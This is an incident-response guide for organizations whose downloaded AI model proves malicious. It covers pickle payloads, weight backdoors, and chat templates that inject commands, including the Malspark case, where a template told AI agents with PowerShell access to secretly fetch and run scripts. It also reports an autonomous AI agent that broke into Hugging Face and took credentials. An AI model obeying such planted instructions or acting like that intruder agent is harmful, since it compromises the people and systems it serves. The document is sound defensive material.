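# Responding when a third-party AI model already in use proves compromised

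## What a downloaded model contains and what can be wrong with it

A third-party AI model is one that one organization makes and another runs. Many makers let anyone download their language models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Most downloads come from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, where makers post their files and other people re-upload them. An organization that uses such a model is its adopter, and the model it downloaded is the upstream model. Adopters usually also modify the model by training it further on their own data, combining it with other models, or shrinking it to fit cheaper hardware.

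Months after someone adopts a model, others may report that it is malicious, or its maker may take it down. What the adopter should do next depends on which part of the download was bad. A malicious script damages the machine that runs it, while malicious behavior trained into the weights corrupts the model's answers without damaging the machine. No antivirus tool will find that behavior.

### The parts of a download

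A downloaded model is a folder of files. For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and the other files are small. A configuration file describes the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. The tokenizer cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that the model handles as numbers, and turns the model's output back into text. The chat template is a short program, usually in the templating language Jinja, that lays out a conversation as one long string with markers for whose turn it is. Some folders also hold loader code, Python scripts that build the model when its architecture is too new or unusual for the standard software.

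*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts from trained artifacts, and this folder contains both. The distinction matters for everything an adopter does later. Configuration, templates and scripts are symbolic artifacts, which a person can read to work out what they do. Weights are trained artifacts, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading them.

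An attacker can also tamper with the small files. Editing the tokenizer can change what the model receives or what the user sees, without changing the weights. A chat template can contain conditions, so an attacker can write one that adds an instruction to the prompt whenever a user mentions a certain word. This works much like a backdoor in the weights, except that an engineer can find it by reading the template and remove it by replacing the file. However, training software usually saves the tokenizer and template alongside each new model, so a bad template can be copied into everything an adopter builds from the original model.

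Adopters tend to check weights using a digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies a file's exact bytes. A digest shows whether two files are the same, but not how the weights were produced. Training does not repeat bit for bit, because the order of operations on the processors and the rounding of numbers vary from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model there. The model would have valid documentation, and an independent rerun on clean machines would give different weights even without an attack, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Format conversion, by contrast, normally gives the same output from the same input, so an adopter can redo that step and compare the results.

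### Which files can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the main danger here. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing a function and calling it. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, which can run a shell command. The command runs while the file is being opened, before the model runs, and has all the permissions of the person or service that opened it. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, uses pickle in its older checkpoint files, which end in .bin, .pt or .pth. Since version 2.6, its loading function accepts only a short list of harmless object types unless the user turns the restriction off. In earlier versions the restriction was optional, and a flaw in it (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even when it was on.

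Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, has no place for code, so a loader has nothing to execute. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. "Safe" refers only to loading, however, and a safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights.

An adopter can also convert pickle files to safetensors. The converted file contains no hostile code, but the conversion has to load the pickle, which runs any payload in it on the converting machine. A pickle may therefore have run earlier even if the adopter finds only safetensors files in production.

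Remote code can also let a downloaded model take over a host, even if the model's weights are sound and stored in the safetensors format. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a loading option, `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. When an engineer turns it on, the library fetches and runs the Python scripts that the configuration file points to. Unless the engineer also pins a revision (one committed version of the repository), the library may later fetch newer scripts than the ones somebody reviewed.

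GGUF falls in between, closer to safetensors. It is the single-file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary hardware, and it packs weights, tokenizer, settings and often the chat template into one file. By design it holds data and no executable code, but the programs that parse it are mostly written in C and C++, where a malformed file can exploit a memory bug. The embedded template can also be dangerous. llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, used to process templates without a sandbox, so a crafted GGUF file could run commands on the host until the maintainers fixed the flaw in 2024 (CVE-2024-34359). The risk from a GGUF file therefore depends on which program opened it, and in which version.

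### Copies and derivatives

A copy is the same model stored somewhere else, whether byte-identical or converted to another format. A derivative is a new model made from an existing one. Derivatives come in five kinds, which differ in how much of the parent model they retain.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights and produces a complete new set of files that runs without the parent model. The new model's digest is unrelated to the parent's, although most of its behavior comes from the parent.

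Adapter training freezes the parent model's weights and trains a small add-on. In the usual method, LoRA, a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter adds about 131,000, less than one percent. The adapter file is therefore small, and it can't be used alone. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the serving software must load it with the exact parent it was trained on, yet no dependency file records or enforces that pairing. An adopter who searches for large files will miss adapters, and deleting the parent breaks every adapter that depends on it.

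Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average of two models, $\theta = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$. The parent models must have the same shape, and in practice they usually share an ancestor. The merged model can inherit problems from any parent, so one bad parent is enough to make it suspect.

Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision, such as four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces the 16 gigabytes to between four and five. The weights change slightly and the file's digest changes completely, but people tend to keep using the parent model's name. A GGUF file can be a copy, if converted at full precision, or a derivative, if converted at four bits. The difference matters little to an adopter during an incident, because both are the upstream model repackaged.

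Distillation trains a new and usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student picks up the teacher's behavior from examples and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so distillation is the hardest of the five to judge and the easiest to lose track of.

Lineage is the record of which model came from which. It forms a graph rather than a tree because merged and distilled models have several parents, some of them in other organizations.

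### Three situations

A load-time payload is hostile code that runs on the host when someone opens the model's files or runs its accompanying scripts. It targets the machine and every key, token, password and session that the machine could read. The weights may be ordinary, since an attacker who wants people to download the model has good reason to make it work well. Cesarano and Monperrus report that researchers disclosed roughly one hundred such models on Hugging Face in February 2024. For the adopter, this is close to a familiar malware incident, except that the malware arrived with a model.

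A behavioral backdoor is a response trained into a model that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The files contain no hostile code. For example, a coding model might write an exploitable function whenever a request names a particular company, and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor changes nothing on the host, so the damage is in the outputs and in what people or programs did with them. Every copy of the model carries the backdoor, and derivatives may too, depending on how they were made.

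When a maker withdraws a model and no malice has been proven, the problem is mostly legal and practical. The maker may have deleted the model over a licensing dispute, over unlawful material in the training data, or without explanation. The adopter's downloaded copy still works, but the adopter may no longer have the right to use it, and the maker may not release any more fixes.

| | Load-time payload | Behavioral backdoor | Withdrawal without proven malice |
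|---|---|---|---|
| What it threatens | Hosts, and the credentials they could read | Outputs, and actions taken on them | The right to use the model, and support for it |
| Taking the model out of service | At once | At once where outputs trigger actions or reach customers | On a schedule that the license and the reason allow |
| Cleaning hosts, replacing credentials | Yes, first priority | Only if outputs could run code or reach secrets | No |
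| Reviewing derivatives | For files made or stored on exposed hosts | All of them, for an inherited trigger | For license terms that pass down |
| Rebuilding | Hosts always; models only if their files are in doubt | On a clean base | Only if the right to use ends |
| Telling others | If data or credentials leaked | If people relied on affected outputs | If contracts or law require it |

The columns can overlap. One repository can hold both a payload and a backdoor, and an attacker whose payload ran on a training machine could have altered other models stored there. A withdrawn model may also turn out to contain a payload or a backdoor once the reason for the withdrawal is known. Someone who receives a vague report probably has to start with the host, because delay does the most harm there. A thief can use a stolen cloud key within minutes, while a backdoor does nothing until it receives its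 trigger.

### The response phases of ordinary software security

The standard US reference for handling security incidents is SP 800-61, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For over a decade, its 2012 edition divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops the damage from spreading, which for a compromised model means taking it out of service. Eradication removes the cause, which includes deleting copies of the model, cleaning hosts and replacing credentials. Recovery is the rebuilding that restores normal service.

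The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that scheme with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Teams apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them. Nelson and colleagues made the change because incidents used to be rare and narrow, and teams usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also stopped describing detailed procedures, which they considered too varied and too changeable for a fixed document. Organizations may use whichever scheme suits them, and much of the AI guidance still uses the older phase names.

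Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US federal law. It covers any event that, without legal authority, damages or is about to damage the secrecy, integrity or accessibility of data or computer systems. It also covers actual or imminent breaches of law or security policy. One of their examples is an attacker who compromises a vendor's software before it reaches customers. A load-time payload fits this definition, and so does a behavioral backdoor, because it damages integrity. A withdrawal doesn't fit unless continued use would break the law or the adopter's own policies, so a firm whose procedures start only when someone declares an incident may not start them for a withdrawal.

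### What the AI-specific guidance adds

Three organizations have published useful guidance that applies these phases to AI, but none of it was written for an adopter whose downloaded model has turned out to be compromised.

The most detailed on process is CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. The coalition dated the framework 27 October 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it the following month together with a paper on signing model files. (Signing helps against tampering between the maker and the adopter. It does nothing against a maker who signs a bad model.)

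CoSAI applies the NIST functions to AI. Under Govern, an organization decides who may push new weights to production. Under Identify, it keeps inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies. Respond includes swapping to safe snapshots and revoking leaked keys, and Recover means retraining or recreating models from trusted baselines. When a model has to go offline, CoSAI makes the incident commander accountable, assigns the work to the machine-learning engineer, and calls for consulting legal staff. It also advises responders to make forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before they contain anything, because an engineer who immediately deletes a malicious model destroys the evidence of what ran.

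CoSAI's advice on eradication is hard for an adopter to apply. For model-level faults, it recommends returning to a secure earlier version, but the adopter may not have one. If the upstream model had a backdoor when it was adopted, every earlier version the adopter kept may have it too. CoSAI's division of duties also fits badly. It makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and consumers responsible for prompts, filtering and detection, but a firm that hosts downloaded weights and trains its own variants does some of both.

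CoSAI's framework comes with six sample playbooks, step-by-step procedures for particular incidents. They cover:

- poisoned training data
- prompt injection through several channels
- injection into an AI system's memory
- poisoned documents in retrieval systems
- theft of cloud credentials through a server's metadata service
- poisoning of an agent's memory and retrieval data

None of the playbooks in CoSAI's October 2025 framework covers a compromised third-party model. The credential playbook would help with part of the response to a payload that runs when the model is loaded, and the data-poisoning playbook is for people who control the model's training. There appears to be no later edition that covers this case. In July 2026, CoSAI still listed the October 2025 framework and no replacement.

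OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) addresses the subject more directly, with a chapter on supply-chain attacks. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. It tells responders to scan model packages for imports that reach the network or run system commands, and to look closely at models that rely on remote code. Its recovery options are realistic: retire and replace the model, roll back, retrain on verified data, confine the model to a sandbox for limited use, or filter its outputs as a stopgap. OWASP also tells responders to keep containment proportionate by finding out which business processes depend on the model's outputs before switching it off.

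OWASP wrote the chapter "primarily" for model development, and sends readers who use a model through an API to the next one. Neither chapter fully fits someone who runs downloaded weights. For internally developed models, OWASP has responders remove the container and disconnect the server. For API models, it has them cut the connection and rotate the secrets. Someone with a malicious download needs to do all of this and also search for copies, a step OWASP describes only for malicious software packages. Several of the backdoor detectors it recommends look for inputs that flip a classifier from one label to another, but a model that writes free text has no such labels. OWASP also advises asking the vendor for a written closure statement, which is sensible when there is a vendor, but an anonymous account on a model hub is very unlikely to provide one.

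The more conceptual *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, keeps the NIST phases and adds two measures of readiness. Observability is how well an organization can see what its AI system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely it can intervene. The institute warns that people who can intervene but can't see what the system is doing tend to shut down more than they need to. This warning applies fairly well to behavioral backdoors, but if the trigger is unknown, a broad shutdown may be the right response because nobody can tell which part of the system is safe. In a list of examples, the institute also mentions switching immediately from a tampered model to an alternative.

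The AI Safety Institute's three worked scenarios are a misled agent, a fine-tune on mislabeled data, and contaminated retrieval data. The fine-tuning scenario is the most useful to an adopter. The developer of the base model insists that the base is fine, the company that fine-tuned it has kept no training logs that could show otherwise, and the customer cannot find the cause. In this scenario the fault lies in the fine-tuning data, but the missing logs would also have blocked the inquiry if the fault had been in the base model.

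*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research, describes the same gap. It calls current response practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Data leaks already fit established procedures, it says, but attacks on the integrity of models largely do not, and they lack clear paths for detection, attribution or repair. Response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten priorities that participants thought most important, which suggests that playbooks are cheap to produce but that the participants did not consider them urgent.

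### A hypothetical firm

Suppose a mid-sized software firm downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from a model hub in March. The weights are in the safetensors format. The repository also has its own loader scripts, so the engineers turn on the remote-code option. They don't pin a revision.

The firm runs the model in two products. One is a support chatbot for customers. The other is an assistant for the firm's own staff, which can search internal documents and call internal tools. Over the spring and summer the machine-learning team builds five more models:

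- Fine-tune A, for support replies, with all weights updated.
- Fine-tune B, for summaries of contracts, also with all weights updated.
- Fine-tune C, for code review, stored as an adapter of about a hundred megabytes.
- A merge, which averages fine-tune A with another company's public fine-tune of the same upstream model.
- A distilled model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of fine-tune B so that it can run on laptops.

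In September someone forwards a report that the repository is malicious, but the report doesn't specify how. If the fault is a load-time payload, the exposure window is about six months, from the first load of a bad revision to its confirmed removal, and it covers the training machines as well as the servers behind the two products. If the fault is a backdoor, the hosts are probably fine, but both products and all five derivatives are suspect, including a laptop model that contains none of the upstream weights. If the maker has only taken the model down and somebody has mistaken that for a sign of malice, the firm may be about to wreck two working products unnecessarily.

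## Judging the report and identifying the affected versions

The message that reaches the hypothetical firm in September contains a repository name and the word "malicious". The firm can't tell from that whether to rebuild servers, examine its fine-tunes or call its lawyers. It first has to learn who found what in which files, and then whether it ever had those files. That usually takes hours, and nobody should delete anything in the meantime, because the firm's cached copy may soon be the only one it can examine.

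### How a report arrives

The most useful reports are researchers' advisories, because they usually state what has to happen before harm occurs. For example, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release, reached Hugging Face's trending list with over 200,000 downloads, and included a script that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows machines. HiddenLayer addressed its advice to people who had cloned the repository and run one of the scripts it named, and an adopter can check both conditions.

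A hub's own warnings provide less information. Hugging Face marks six files as unsafe on the page of nono31's *malicious-models-repo*. It names the import behind the warning for the pickle files, such as `posix.system`, which passes a command to the operating system, but shows only the word "Unsafe" for a 298-megabyte GGUF file. An adopter who downloaded a model in March will probably miss a label that appears in September unless somebody checks the page again.

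Sometimes the first sign of a compromise is a failed download. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files were a credential stealer, and that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. But hubs also remove models for other reasons. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the removal of a model marketed for cyberattacks, which is a matter of content policy and doesn't imply that the files would harm whoever downloads them. Makers also rename repositories or make them private. A missing page is a reason to ask the hub and the maker what happened, and to protect the cached copy.

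Informal reports are sometimes mistaken. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file as malicious. The file was a labeled demonstration of a bug in a file reader, and the user withdrew the report with the words "My mistake". The firm's forwarded message could also be mistaken, so the firm should trace it back to whoever examined the files.

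### What a scanner flag proves

Most model scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it imports with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. A flag therefore means the file uses a function an attacker could use, but ordinary models use some of the same functions.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, measured how often Hugging Face's scan results mislead. They collected 10,023 repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with over a thousand downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 files: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 unsafe files and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that call `getattr`, a routine Python function, to rebuild one of their layers. In their tests, PickleScan,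 the pickle scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 (25.4 percent) of the 697 benign files it managed to scan. Because the sample covered only popular repositories, the share of real attacks behind an "unsafe" label is probably higher among obscure uploads.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 8 (1.4 percent) as malicious, which is about 70 false alarms for each malicious model. A firm that rebuilt its servers after every flag would waste nearly all of that work.

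The scanners also miss attacks. Ali and Case tested them on the 84 malicious and 252 benign files in the dataset from *PickleBall* (2025). They also built ModelShield, a tool that runs a model in isolation and monitors its system calls. They used it to search 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, found 41 malicious models, and ran the other scanners on those models.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 | Share detected of the 41 found on Hugging Face |
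|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 100%, by construction |

*PickleBall* reports the same 9 misses for ModelScan but no false positives, so these results may depend on the scanner's version or settings. ModelShield found the 41 models itself, so the last column can't show attacks that it missed. In the 10,000-model check, it caught 5 of the 8. Of its 37 misses on the test set, 23 were files that had been labeled malicious because they demonstrate an attack, but they did nothing harmful when run, and most only printed text. An adopter's own "malicious model" may also be a harmless demonstration.

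A reassuring label is also weak evidence. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face displays the most severe result from any of its scanners, which raises both detections and false alarms. But the same study found that malicious files in Skops, a format none of the scanners supported, received the label "Safe". In 2025 ReversingLabs found deliberately broken malicious pickle files that PickleScan couldn't parse properly. The hub's other two scanners found no problem with them, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

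More recently, scanners failed to flag a supposed Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found in March 2026. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker command of the machine. The model had been up for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the hub had returned "No issue" or was still queued, according to the advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). But anyone who looked at the file list could have seen that the weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes, when the model should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights.

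To confirm that a file in an unsafe format is malicious, someone has to check which function it calls and with what arguments. Using `getattr` to fetch a layer of the network is ordinary model loading, while a system command that opens a connection to an outside address is an attack. Qin and colleagues inspected their files with `pickletools`, a standard Python module that lists a pickle's instructions without executing them. An engineer can do the same for one suspect file in an afternoon.

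Their scanner, DITTO, automates this reading with a language model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the benign ones, which is far better than the older tools. But malicious models are rare, and if 8 in 10,000 were malicious, even this rate would produce about nine false alarms per real attack. Headline totals can also include false alarms. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. These are flags, and nobody has confirmed most of them as attacks.

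### Five malicious models in November 2026

The Malspark case shows why the date and exact version of a download matter. On 26 November, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in the GGUF format and from two accounts. Düzgün (2026) published the findings on the Malspark project's site the next day, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. By then, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads.

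An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the files on 22 and 24 November, advertising both as "uncensored" versions of known models. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of a GGUF file that the header lists, so it ignored the extra bytes and the model worked normally. The program, which its author called ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer, steals browser passwords and mines cryptocurrency.

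Nothing in the first uploads would have started the hidden program. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced both. The new template instructs the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user runs that line, it extracts the program from the model file and starts it. Loading the model does not start the program.

Each Mir2k model has at least three versions, which carry different risks. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the account rewrote the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first rewrite looked for the model file at a fixed place in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. Someone who downloaded the model on 24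 November has the trojan on disk but no prompt to run it, while someone whose software fetched the file again on 27 November has both, possibly without having chosen to download it again. The download totals for the two models, 1,488 and 458, don't separate earlier downloads from later ones.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. Its three repositories held identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contains the words "What is", the model's template inserts a false system instruction that tells any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it out of sight. Success depends on whether the model obeys and what the agent has permission to do. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

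Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alarm on the live files. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, and Faisal puts the download count by then at 2,807. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available on 29 November from Ollama, another distributor of models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading the model, because Ollama publishes a manifest of each model's digests and the SHA-256 value there matched the malicious file's.

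The word "victims" in Malspark's headline overstates what the count shows, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a file several times. Düzgün concludes that the number of affected users is equal to or lower than the download count, though one download into a company's internal model store could reach many machines. The number of people who ran the commands is unknown.

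Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a tool that checks templates and trailing bytes and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick hadn't tested it and advises reading its code first and running it in isolation, since the project was two days old. That seems right, because an incident is a bad time to install unfamiliar software in a hurry. The rebuilt file also keeps any problems in the weights, which in this case came from an unknown uploader.

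The count of five depends on the definition used. *Canary*, an undated audit, lists 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, counting any template that conditionally rewrites what the model tells the user. Such templates are rare under either definition, and an adopter can find them by reading the template inside the file it downloaded. It shouldn't rely on the hub's web page for this, because Pillar Security, which described the technique in 2025, found that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

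### Tying the report to exact files

A responder needs to know which revisions the organization loaded and the digests of the files in them. The repository name isn't enough to identify a version, because the contents change with every commit.

Even a firm that never pinned a revision can often work out which one it used. By default, Hugging Face's download library keeps a cache on each machine with one folder per revision, named by its commit hash, and stores large files under their SHA-256 digests. Scripts loaded through the remote-code option go into a separate module folder, also sorted by commit. The responder should recompute the digests from the files, because a file's name in the cache only records the value the hub reported at download. If someone has rebuilt a server and lost its cache, the dates in the deployment logs and the repository's commit history at least give a range of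 possible revisions.

| What the responder has | What a match establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Someone fetched a model from the reported source | Renamed files, re-uploads, internal mirrors |
| Commit hash | The exact version of every file in the repository | The same files under another account |
| SHA-256 digest | The same bytes, under any name | Converted files, and files with any edit |
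| YARA rule, a pattern to search for inside files | The file contains known hostile content | Compressed or rewritten payloads |
| Traces on the host | The payload probably ran there | Payloads that left none |

A matching digest proves that the adopter has the reported file, but a mismatch doesn't rule out another compromised version. A GGUF file includes the template, so the digest changed when Mir2k changed the template. An adopter that searched only for the digest of the last armed version would miss the 24 November download, which also contained the trojan.

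Responders shouldn't wait for a CVE number. CVE is the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and each entry describes a flaw in a product that someone can fix. The entry for the llama-cpp-python flaw, for example, doesn't name any of the models that might exploit it. A model built to be malicious has no flaw to patch, so it usually won't get an entry. A partial exception is the compression tool xz, whose backdoored releases received CVE-2024-3094 in 2024. A well-known maker's model might be treated the same way if an attacker had altered it.

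Another database, OSV, gives malicious software packages identifiers that begin with MAL. It organizes them by package registry, such as PyPI for Python, and a repository on a model hub doesn't normally get an identifier. Platforms may also not agree that there is a vulnerability to catalog. TechIntelPro reports that when Pillar Security told Hugging Face and LM Studio about poisoned templates in June 2025, both declined to class them as a direct vulnerability and left the vetting to users.

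A CVE number in a scanner's output doesn't mean the model is malicious. Ali and Case found that some of ModelAudit's 91 false alarms occurred because ordinary weight files matched its pattern for a 2026 vulnerability.

Responders exchange the identifiers in the table. ThreatRoundup's account of the Malspark case, for example, lists repository names, the trojan's SHA-256 digest, four YARA rules, and the files and folders the trojan leaves behind. An organization can use the package URL standard to record a repository and revision in its own inventory as one string, in the form `pkg:huggingface/owner/name@commit`.

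### Saving the evidence before anyone deletes it

ThreatRoundup tells people who downloaded any of the five Malspark models to delete them, which is reasonable advice for someone with one home computer. KIberblick's advice is better for an organization: stop using the file, tell the security team, and delete nothing until someone has settled whether the file is needed as evidence. Without the file, a firm may be unable to establish which version it ran, and therefore which machines and dates it needs to investigate.

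A workable order is:

1. Suspend the jobs that clear caches, replace containers or download the model again. Extend the retention of logs, including prompts, outputs and the commands that agents ran.
2. If hostile code may be running on a machine, cut its network connection but leave it switched on, and capture its memory before its disk. KIberblick warns against ending the ollie process, because the trojan marks itself as critical to the system and Windows crashes when it stops. That would lose the memory.
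3. Copy the whole model folder to read-only storage, with the small files, the scripts and the cache's revision folders. Use ordinary file-copying tools and never load the model to do it.
4. Compute a SHA-256 digest for each file at that moment. Keep the list somewhere else, with a note of who made the copy, when, and from which machine.
5. Save the outside record as well: the repository page, its commit history, the scanner labels, any discussion, and the advisory itself.

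The last step is easy to skip, but outside evidence disappears quickly. The timdedid script was already unavailable when Düzgün looked for it.

Copying 16 gigabytes takes minutes, so preserving a copy rarely delays the response much. If a machine may currently be sending out credentials, disconnecting it comes before copying.

### Sorting the report into one of the three situations

The Malspark models don't fit neatly into the three situations. They have no load-time payload, since opening the file runs nothing, and no behavioral backdoor in the strict sense, since the trigger is in the template rather than learned in training. In practice, responders should treat the outputs as backdoored and any host where a person or an agent ran a command from the model as exposed. They should also check fine-tunes made from the weights for a copied template and for any changes an unknown uploader may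 have made to the weights.

A procedure that copes with such mixed cases asks about each kind of file in turn:

1. Find the first-hand source and write down which repository, revisions and files it names.
2. Search for them by name and by digest, including in internal stores. If the organization never had the model in any form, record that and stop.
3. Ask whether any file in the loaded revisions could have run code in the way the organization loaded it. That covers pickle files, scripts with the remote-code option on, and GGUF files opened by a program with a known flaw. If none could, skip the next step.
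4. Read those files. If they contain a hostile instruction, or a credible advisory describes one, this is a load-time payload. Treat it as one too if nobody can finish reading them within a day.
5. Read the chat template and compare the configuration and tokenizer with the original maker's. If the template hides an instruction, treat the case as Malspark's.
6. If the report describes behavior that someone trained into the weights, treat it as a behavioral backdoor until tests suggest otherwise. Clean files don't refute such a report.
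7. If the maker or the hub has removed the model, nobody alleges malice and the earlier steps turned up nothing, treat it as a withdrawal. Reopen the question when the reason becomes known.

An organization shouldn't stop at the first match, since one repository can have several faults.

When evidence is incomplete, the adopter's default response should depend on where the report came from. A scanner flag with no supporting evidence has odds of about 70 to 1 of being false, so it is enough to halt new deployments and have somebody read the flagged instruction the same day. If a researcher has published the hostile code, or a flag coincides with something odd such as a 10-kilobyte weight file, the adopter should assume a load-time payload and start protecting its hosts while it continues reading the code. It should also assume a backdoor wherever the model's outputs trigger actions. After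 an unexplained removal, low-risk uses can continue for a short period that the adopter sets in advance. These defaults reflect a judgment that reading a file takes little effort, rebuilding servers takes a lot, and a stolen cloud key may be worse than either.

The hypothetical firm's weights are in safetensors, so they can't have run anything, but the loader scripts could have. In JFrog's fake Llama model, a configuration file pointed to hostile Python scripts, and Hugging Face gave no warning about a later version that had no weights. The firm should collect the scripts from every machine's module folder, sort them by commit and read what changed. If hostile lines first appear in a July revision, the exposure window begins when a machine first loaded that revision, not in March. Any machine that loaded only the March scripts is then at much lower risk. If the scripts are clean in every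 revision, the firm can check the template next, and then the model's behavior.

### When the report is about the hub

Sometimes the report concerns the site that distributed the model. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). An autonomous AI agent system had got in through its dataset-processing pipeline, taken credentials and reached several internal clusters. The company closed the entry point, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

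For an adopter, the important sentence makes two claims, the second stronger than the first. Hugging Face had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (the apps it hosts). It had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. Verifying a file means comparing it with a reference that the intruder couldn't have changed. A company can do that for software it builds itself. But other people upload the millions of models on Hugging Face, and for many of those models the only independent reference is on the uploader's own machines.

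How much "no evidence" is worth depends on how good the search was. If $p$ is the probability of tampering before the search and $m$ is the chance that the search would miss it, the probability that remains after finding nothing is

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}$$

If the starting value were 1 percent, a number invented for illustration, a search that misses half of all tampering would lower it to about 0.5 percent, and one that misses a twentieth would lower it to about 0.05 percent. If nobody looked, $m$ is 1 and the value stays at 1 percent. Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, which should have revealed many kinds of tampering, but the disclosure gives no basis for estimating $m$ for a particular model.

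An adopter with an older copy can learn more about its own model. The hypothetical firm downloaded its copy in March, four months before the intrusion became public. It should download the same revision again to isolated storage, without loading it, and compare the digests of the two copies. Downloading the files is better than relying on the digests the hub lists, since an intruder might have changed one and not the other.

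| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Same revision, same digests | The hub now serves the same files as in March |
| Newer revision, different digests | Somebody with write access changed the files, so the firm should read the commits |
| Same revision, different digests | This should not happen, because the commit hash fixes the files' digests. Recompute to rule out a damaged copy, then treat it as tampering |

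A match doesn't prove the model is safe, since files that were already malicious in March will still match. The March list also has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, so a list the firm kept only in a private repository on the same hub would be poor evidence.

The firm also has to check the cache on each of its other machines separately, because nobody pinned a revision and a server redeployed in August may hold files from August. An adopter with no copy from before the intrusion can ask the model's maker for digests from its training machines, or ask another organization that downloaded the same revision earlier. If neither can help, the adopter has only Hugging Face's statement that it found no evidence of tampering.

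## Finding every copy and every derivative

Once an adopter knows which revisions are bad, it has to find every copy and derivative of them. The hypothetical firm can name two products and five derivatives from memory, but there are probably more. Engineers convert models to run on their laptops, build them into container images and leave half-finished training runs in storage, often without telling anyone. The firm should block new downloads before it starts looking, so that its servers don't add copies during the search.

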